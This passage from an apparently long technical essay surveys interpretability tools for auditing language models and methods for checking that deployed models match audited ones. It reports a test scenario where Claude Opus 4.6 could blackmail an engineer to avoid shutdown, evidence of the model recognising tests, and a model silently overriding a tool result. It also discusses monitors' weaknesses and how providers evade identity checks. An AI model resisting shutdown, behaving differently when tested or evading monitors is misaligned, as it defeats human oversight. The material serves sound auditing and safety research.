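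Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had in production. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term. When the researchers changed a feature to see its effect, they kept the error term so that the rest of the activation stayed the same. They found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned that a model can represent lying without lying.

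Such interventions can also exaggerate a feature's role. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) studies a feature for evolution and adaptation that was active on a biology question. When the researchers set it to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. They could change the answer only by setting the feature to about −20, although its dictionary never produces negative values. The feature's label was reasonable, but the model didn't need the feature to answer this question.

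### A replacement model for a single prompt

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used error terms to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Their method, circuit tracing, starts from a cross-layer transcoder, a set of small networks that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using a few active features at a time. The imitation is rough, and when they put their largest transcoder into an 18-layer research model, the modified model's most likely token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

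To explain a particular prompt, they correct the imitation until it matches:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors (such as the $\sigma$ in LayerNorm) and the output of every feed-forward layer.
2. They replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's features. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the recorded output and the imitation.
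3. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The resulting replacement model gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. Because the attention and normalisation are frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The researchers can therefore draw a graph of what influenced the answer. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin".

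The error terms are also in the graph, but nothing leads into them, so the graph can't show what caused them. Their share of the influence varies from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues score each graph by how much of the influence on the answer runs from the prompt through features alone. The Anthropic team got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Like Steerling-8B's residual, the error terms make the replacement match the original exactly, whether or not the features are right. But the replacement may respond differently from the original when someone changes a feature. Suppose a feed-forward layer outputs $a^2$, where $a$ is the strength of an earlier feature, and the transcoder approximates this as $1.5a$. On a prompt where $a$ is 2, the original outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the error term is 1. If an auditor switches the earlier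 feature off, the original outputs 0 but the replacement outputs 1, because its error term stays at the value recorded before the change.

Frozen attention causes a similar problem. A feature may matter mainly because it makes a later head attend to a particular word. The graph shows what the head copied from that word, but not why the head attended to it. If the auditor removes the feature from the original model, the head may attend to a different word, but it can't do so in the replacement model because attention there is frozen.

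The researchers therefore tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as the graph predicted. They also found that the replacement model's predictions became less accurate as the effects of a change passed through more layers. An auditor can use a graph to decide what to test, but should base the conclusion on how the original model responds.

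### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one property that the auditor has chosen in advance. It computes

$$p=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a learned list of weights, $b$ is a learned offset and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. To build a probe for deception, an auditor could record activations from a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones, then fit $w$ and $b$ to tell them apart. The model's own weights stay fixed. The finished probe needs only one multiplication per entry in the activation, so a developer can run it on every token.

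A probe can succeed without detecting what the auditor intended. If every deceptive answer in the training set followed an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the instruction and miss a model that lies unprompted. It may also detect information that is present in the activation but doesn't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues trace this problem to work from 2016 to 2019 that used probes to catalogue the grammatical information in models' activations, and they urge care about what the presence of information can show. The auditor can remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. The auditor can also train a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well on its training examples, the first probe's success on its own training examples means little.

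### Translating activations into text

A probe gives one number for one question. *LatentQA* instead finetunes a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. This requires training examples that pair activations with answers, but nobody has a list of correct answers for what a model's activations represent.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct answers by training two models together. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays frozen. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

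$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\,\mathbb E_{z}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

so the verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text helps the reconstructor. The researchers first finetune both copies on summaries written by Claude, since otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. The summaries alone let the reconstructor explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

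The introspection adapters described earlier change the model that reports on itself. In this method, the modified copies only read activations from the original, so they can't change its behaviour, although they can misreport it.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had computed the answer beforehand, and a separate attribution graph supported this.

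The texts also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts were more reliable about general themes than about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. Deleting a true claim from a text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

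The two copies could also develop a private code, as a model trained for informative reasoning could. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a code.

Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the verbaliser's texts described a constructed scenario. No one can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how often the texts mentioned testing. The texts mentioned it more often when a test was more obvious, and less often after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. The method flagged only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were about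 designing evaluations.

The researchers' interventions give some further support. They edited the verbaliser's text so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. Even when the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. The text captured something that influenced the rhyme, but did not fully describe the plan.

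### Readers in production

Tools that read a model's activations have become more important as written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also reports that tools for translating activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

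Even a fairly accurate monitor can be hard to rely on when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations will include 100 harmful ones. The monitor will catch 90 of those, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, so the developer needs another way to check them.

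If the developer lets a monitor block answers, the monitor becomes part of the deployed system, and the safety tests have to include it.

If auditors read a model without changing it and find no deception, they can rule out the possibility that a modification removed it. They may still have missed it, but they can estimate how often that happens by testing their method on copies of the model with planted behaviours.

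### Reading neurons directly

If a model's own neurons are readable, an auditor may not need a dictionary or a model adapted to one. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In 2023, OpenAI researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure. Several 2026 studies argue that neurons are much more readable than that.

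In many current language models, a feed-forward neuron computes a single number $a$ from its input $x$ and adds a fixed vector $w$ to the activation in proportion to it:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \text{contribution}=a\,w$$

The lists $g$ and $u$ are learned weights. The SiLU function stays close to zero for negative inputs and lets large positive ones through, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of $u\cdot x$ determines whether the neuron adds $w$ or subtracts it. The two signs can serve different functions, and researchers call each sign a pole.

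In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to mix concepts because they grow from one use into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary, and the percentages depend on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job.

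Some of Cammarata's clearest evidence comes from a retrained version of InceptionV1, an older image network. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This suggests that better architectures produce more readable networks. It doesn't make the original InceptionV1 any easier to audit, although Cammarata argues that its neurons were less tangled than they seemed.

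The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests an unchanged language model more systematically. The model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, since most random passages have little to do with a given neuron's topic, such as Colorado. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.

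Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. To read the vector $w$, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a small change in an activation would make more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automated description of when it fires didn't include this shared name.

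Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor could therefore read how the model recalls the fact, though no single neuron would be enough to explain it fully.

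The lens, like other methods of reading a model, can be wrong. It averages over many positions in the text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

The strongest objection to the neuron findings is that large models still need many neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a perfect label, an auditor would struggle to work out what they do together. Tigges and colleagues' headline figure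 also understates the share needed in the model they tested, because they left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the Tigges rule kept about 18% of the active neurons.

In two other mixtures of experts, much of the neurons' apparent clarity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. An expert's neurons seem selective partly because they receive such a narrow range of tokens. The post doesn't test for this effect in Goodfire's model, and it measures how many neurons a model needs, not whether they are readable, so it doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure.

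These counts cover everything the model does on a token, but explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly through neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found contrary evidence in AlexNet, an early image network, whose neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the directions along which its activations vary most. Cammarata's results for InceptionV1 suggest that this may be due to AlexNet's older architecture.

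In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so training a classifier still helps with practical monitoring. Steering a model through its neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. An auditor has good reason to try reading the neurons before asking a developer to modify the model, but would still have to explain the attention layers, which contain no such neurons.

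### Whether a reader survives an update

Developers update their models often, and a reader trained on one version may misread the next. Moving a reader from a base model to its chat version is a useful test, because finetuning changes the weights but keeps the architecture. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. The dictionaries worked well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version differed unusually strongly from its base.

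A dictionary with good average reconstruction can still fail to capture what the update added. In a later study of the small Qwen chat model, Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on web text represented the direction behind refusals poorly, and that dictionaries trained on conversations did better.

Farrell and colleagues provide indirect evidence that knowledge from pretraining is easier to read after an update. They took an open-source dictionary built on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and used ten of its features to suppress biology knowledge in the chat version. When they replaced the features' directions with random ones, the suppression was much weaker and the damage to ordinary text was greater. The base model's directions therefore still had specific effects in the chat model, at least for biology.

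Activations can also shift because users write different kinds of text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* measures the resulting mismatch by comparing the main directions in the new activations with those the dictionary covers:

$$\Delta=\lVert\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dict}}\rVert_F$$

Each $\Pi$ is a matrix that keeps the part of an activation lying along one of these sets of directions and discards the rest. The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The paper proves that the additional reconstruction loss lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$, so any mismatch increases this loss.

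Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary covers only one direction. On familiar text, the average squared length is 10 along that direction and 1 at right angles to it, so the dictionary misses 1/11 of the total, or about 9%. If new text turns the main direction by 30 degrees, the dictionary misses (10 sin² 30° + cos² 30°)/11 = 3.25/11, or about 30%, even though the model hasn't changed.

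The paper's remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts the directions to fit the new activations. This needs no labelled data or further gradient training, and it matched or beat retraining on how well the features accounted for the model's outputs. The encoder stays fixed, so a given activation still produces the same feature scores. But the directions behind those scores have moved, and the old feature labels may no longer fit. The tests changed the text but not the model. If the model were updated, the encoder would also receive activations from different weights, and the auditor would have to check the feature labels even more carefully.

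Text readers have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a separate pair of models for each of the three Claude models they studied. A developer who updates a model can start from the old reader, but should test it again on labelled examples and planted behaviours before relying on it.

Neurons have an advantage here because finetuning leaves each one in the same place, so an auditor can compare it with its earlier version. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuned models reuse the functions their neurons learned in pretraining, and that this comparison helps auditors find hidden behaviours. They also compared neurons in models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge after this training may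 still contain that knowledge.

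## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was audited

An audit protects users only if the developer deploys the model that was audited, whether that is the original or a modified version. The auditor therefore needs an exact record of what the audit covered and a way to compare it with the system users reach. The comparison has to cover more than the weights, which are the easiest part to check.

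### What a deployed model consists of

A developer can identify a file of weights by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The table shows which changes a hash of the base weights would detect.

| Part of the deployed model | Example of a change | Detected? |
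|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Another round of finetuning | Yes |
| Low-rank adapter | Detaching it | Only if the developer had merged it into the weights |
| Inserted module | Removing a dictionary | No, if it has its own file |
| Numerical precision | Rounding to four bits | Only if the developer hashes the rounded weights |
| Inference software | A faster attention routine | No |
| Generation settings | Switching off reasoning | No |
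| Instructions | A new system prompt | No |
| Filters and monitors | A higher threshold for blocking | No |
| Tools and memory | Access to a user's email | No |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is a design for proving which model wrote an answer. It has the provider commit to the weights and to other parts of the system, including the number formats, tokenizer, hidden prompts, sampling rule and stopping rule. Even a complete list of hashes shows only what the developer hashed, so someone still has to check that the server loaded the same files.

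### How an audited module can disappear

The four versions of Gemma-2-9B compared earlier have the same base weights and therefore the same base-weight hash. An auditor who checked only that hash could not tell which version users were getting.

A developer may have good commercial reasons to remove a module. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B runs with seven dictionaries of 65,536 features each. The model's activations have 4,096 entries, so scoring every feature takes 4,096 × 65,536, or about 268 million, multiplications per dictionary for each token. The seven dictionaries together need about 1.9 billion, on top of roughly 8 billion for the model itself. An engineer who removed them would save almost a fifth of the computation, but users would get an unaudited model, even though nobody meant to deceive them.

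A module can also be active for only part of a response. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, train an adapter that leaves a secret statistical mark in the summary of a model's reasoning. The provider switches it on only while the model writes the summary. If a separate process writes the answer, the mark is evidence only about the summary. The record of a deployed model should therefore state when each module is active.

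### An order of work for a modified model

A developer who wants to ship a modified model can avoid most of these problems by doing things in the right order:

1. **Modify.** The developer makes every planned change first, including compression to the precision that it will use in production.
2. **Freeze.** Training stops, and nobody edits the weights, adapters or modules after this point.
3. **Test.** The auditor studies the frozen version, and the developer runs the safety tests on it with the production software and instructions. Running them with and without the filters shows how much of the safety depends on the filters.
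4. **Record.** The developer hashes each part, then hashes the list of hashes. The auditor puts the resulting string in the audit report.
5. **Deploy.** The release software recomputes the hashes and refuses to start if any of them differ.
6. **Retest after any change.** Even a small change gives a new string, which tells everyone that the old report no longer describes the whole system.

How much the developer has to retest depends on what changed. A new filter doesn't affect findings about the model's internals, but the developer has to repeat the tests of the complete system. A new system prompt changes the activations, so a finding about why the model refuses something may no longer hold. If the weights change, the developer has to repeat both the audit and the safety tests.

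This procedure is harder to apply to agents that change while they work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey agents that update their own memory, tools or weights in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. A stored note that was harmless in one task can become dangerous if the agent later treats it as an instruction with wider authority. They conclude that safety needs checking at every update and again when the agent reuses what it stored. For such an agent, the record would have to specify the rules for updates, and the tests would have to cover long sequences of updates.

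### Testing identity from outputs

People outside the company usually can't inspect its servers, but they can compare an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. (An endpoint is an address that accepts requests for a model.) Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a two-sample test based on the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

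Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the endpoint, and $k$ measures how similar two texts are. Suppose $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and that the trusted copy answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%, while the endpoint does the reverse. Two answers from the same source match 52% of the time, and one answer from each source match 48% of the time. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two sources had the same distribution.

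Small samples differ by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy to expect when the endpoint serves the audited model. The auditor can estimate this by pooling the answers, then repeatedly assigning them to the two sources at random and recomputing the discrepancy. If the observed discrepancy is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the test flags the endpoint.

The 2024 test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the distortions its designers tried, using an average of 10 samples per prompt. That summer they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's reference weights. A provider might have compressed, watermarked or finetuned the model, and the test doesn't show which. It can also miss changes. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it always detected compressed versions of smaller models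 less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, about as often as a test at the usual 5% level flags an unmodified endpoint.

### Honest differences in serving

An honest provider can serve the right weights at a different temperature, with a different system prompt or with reasoning switched off. The hypothesis that the provider is honest is therefore composite, meaning that it allows many distributions of answers instead of one:

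$$H_0:\quad Q=P_{M,c}\ \text{ for some } c\in\mathcal C$$

Here $Q$ is the endpoint's distribution, $M$ is the claimed model and $\mathcal C$ is the set of configurations that count as honest. A test that compares the endpoint with only one of these configurations will wrongly flag providers that use the others. More data makes this worse, because the test detects the harmless difference more reliably.

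In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on services that run coding agents. When they tested their own measures of agent behaviour against a single configuration, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the number of tasks quadrupled. They also ran six existing tests on honest services that used Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations. Three of these tests flagged every audit of an honest service that had switched reasoning off.

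An auditor can't solve this just by tolerating larger differences. Lu and colleagues tested three alterations: compressing the model to four bits, making an edit intended to preserve its behaviour, and removing its tendency to refuse requests. On coding tasks, three of the honest configurations were further from the default than any altered model. Their median distances were 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units, compared with 1.7 to 3.1 for the altered models. When the tolerance was wide enough to accept every honest service, the check detected none of the alterations.

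An ordinary identity test could accept a model that no longer refuses anything, which is a serious weakness for safety work. Coding tasks seldom give a model reason to refuse, so an auditor should include prompts that do. Lu and colleagues instead combine several kinds of evidence and compare the service with each authorised configuration separately. They reject the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. On average, a randomly chosen substitute looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen service running an authorised configuration about 99% of the time. For substitutes made by blending the claimed weights with a related model's, the figure was 88%.

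Their method requires a list of authorised configurations, which the audit record can supply. If the developer has committed to a single configuration, the auditor has far fewer innocent explanations to allow for when outputs differ, and can detect smaller changes with the same number of prompts.

### Seven inconsistent endpoints out of 28

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests an endpoint with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Almost every model knows the common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. For some facts in between, one model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The auditor records several hundred such answers from the official endpoint, then counts how often the suspect endpoint's answers differ. In controlled trials, this method caught all 155 substitutions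 that would have made economic sense for a provider and wrongly flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the advertised model.

Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six platforms that resell access to models, and found seven inconsistent with their references. Six of the seven were listed as Claude models. On one platform, answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the recorded answers 47.9% of the time, while the official endpoint's answers differed from its own earlier ones 4.3% of the time.

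A flag shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not why. The honest variations in the controlled trials included new system prompts and temperatures, but not different reasoning modes. When Lu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning preset, it flagged the honest service in 67.5% of audits. Some of the seven endpoints may therefore have been serving the right weights. But on seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 in two price tiers, the method flagged the cheap tier on five and the expensive tier on one, which fits cost-cutting better than random differences in configuration.

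All of these endpoints belonged to resellers, so the official endpoint could serve as the reference. When an auditor is checking whether the developer itself has deployed the audited model, the official endpoint is the one being tested, so the auditor needs reference answers collected during the audit.

### Substituting only some requests

A provider can save money with less risk of detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The two-sample test above looks for a shift in the whole distribution, and a small share of substituted answers barely moves it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore score every answer separately under the claimed model:

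$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

At token $t$, the surprisal $s_t$ is the claimed model's cross-entropy loss on that token, with expected value $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. An answer from the claimed model should usually score near zero. The method first adjusts the assumed temperature until the whole batch's scores centre on zero, which removes much of the effect of legitimate differences in serving. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the worst legitimate configuration would produce.

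The table gives the chance of detecting a provider from 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model and substitute | 5% of requests substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, previous release, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, previous release, long answers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Same substitute from the developer's platform, long answers | 0% | 0% | 7% |
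| Gemma-4-31B, smaller sibling, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, smaller sibling, long answers | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The third row matters most here. A previous release may lack the safety training that the auditor examined, yet it can write text to which the current release assigns very high probability. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help distinguish the two releases.

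Lower substitution rates are even harder to detect. With short Qwen answers, the method flags an endpoint only if more than 7 of 200 answers are atypical. A provider that substitutes 1% of requests would contribute about two, so it would almost never exceed the threshold. The method also needs the claimed model's weights to compute the scores, so most outsiders can't use it on closed models. Fang and colleagues' method doesn't need the weights, but it reached 95% detection only when the provider replaced at least 15% to 34% of requests with a budget model, or 22% to 55% with a model of similar class.

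These rates assume that the provider chooses at random which requests to send to another model. If it recognises the test prompts and sends them all to the genuine model, more testing doesn't help. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tries to make recognition difficult by asking everyday questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", since models differ in the answers they give most often. With 40 combinations of question and language, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. But a provider that sends only chemistry requests to another model would pass this test without recognising it, because the everyday questions would all go to the genuine model.

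### Hardware attestation

A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). A user can check that signature against the manufacturer's key before sending anything. If the measured software loads only weights, adapters and instructions whose hashes match the audit record, the signature ties the whole configuration to the audit.

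This protection now slows a well-configured system only slightly. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared runs with protection on and off on the same Nvidia B200 machine. Throughput when serving models fell by about 1% to 3% on a well-configured system, and by 30% to 40% on standard software because of avoidable settings. They measured speed and assumed the protection was secure.

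Users have to trust the chip maker and the design of the protected area. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that researchers have long known of attacks that extract secrets through side effects such as timing. It adds that customers can't check anything unless the provider opens the system to them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), recent designs have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks. Such attacks are a particular concern when the developer under audit owns the building where the machines are.

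### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that the committed model computed that answer, and anyone can check the proof quickly.

A simple example shows how checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a server claims that the matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$. A user can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and check that

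$$A(Br)=Cr$$

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and a wrong $C$ will almost never pass if $r$ comes from a large enough range. Proofs of inference extend this kind of check to the whole network and can also keep the weights secret. Producing them takes a lot of computation because the proof has to account for every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

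The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model, based on a separate proof for each token. Newer systems, such as FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), prove the whole sequence at once. *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use, compared with 30.2 for the 2024 system behind the earlier estimate. For 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, this comes to about 15 seconds instead of 13 minutes, though part of the gain comes from a newer chip. Proving is still far slower than running the model. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text.

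*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the record of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The method replaces cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones, so its guarantee is weaker.

FlashProve's proof is also about a stand-in for the deployed model. Song points out that it covers a version that computes with integers, while the production system uses floating-point numbers. The two can diverge on long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely.

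Song's own design checks the floating-point computation directly, but only at randomly chosen places. By default, it guarantees detection only if at least half the computation is wrong. Each sample has at least a ½ chance of landing on a faulty part, so 105 samples all miss with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹. But a provider that substituted just under half the tokens in every answer could pass. Lowering the detection threshold from a half to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as many samples. The first version also leaves out external classifiers, so a provider could weaken a safety filter without affecting the proof.

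Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer, but not whether that model is safe. If the committed model has a hidden backdoor, the proofs will still be valid, because that model did produce the answer. They will also be valid if the auditor examined a modified model but the developer committed to the original, in which case users are getting the unaudited model. Attestation and proofs support a safety claim only when the commitment matches the configuration in the audit report.

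### What the rules say about modified versions

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and the law sets no numerical threshold. A developer could reasonably treat removing a dictionary as a minor change, even though doing so would invalidate an audit that relied on the dictionary.

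Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, a developer can skip the independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. A model modified for interpretability could meet the benchmark condition too easily, because such modifications often lower capability. The modified model can score slightly worse on chemistry questions and also refuse fewer dangerous ones. The condition about known differences covers this only if the developer has tested for it, so the paired safety tests described earlier are worth running.

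Rules for medical devices deal with planned changes in more detail. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could similarly agree with its auditor in advance which prompts, filters or numerical precision settings it may change, which tests each change requires, and which results would stop the release.

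A contract with an outside assessor should be equally specific and identify the configuration by its hash. If it names only the model, the developer could provide an early snapshot, a version without filters or a copy with an interpretability adapter attached and still meet the terms. The contract should also require the developer to report any later change, and give the assessor the right to repeat the affected tests before the developer uses the old findings to describe the new version.
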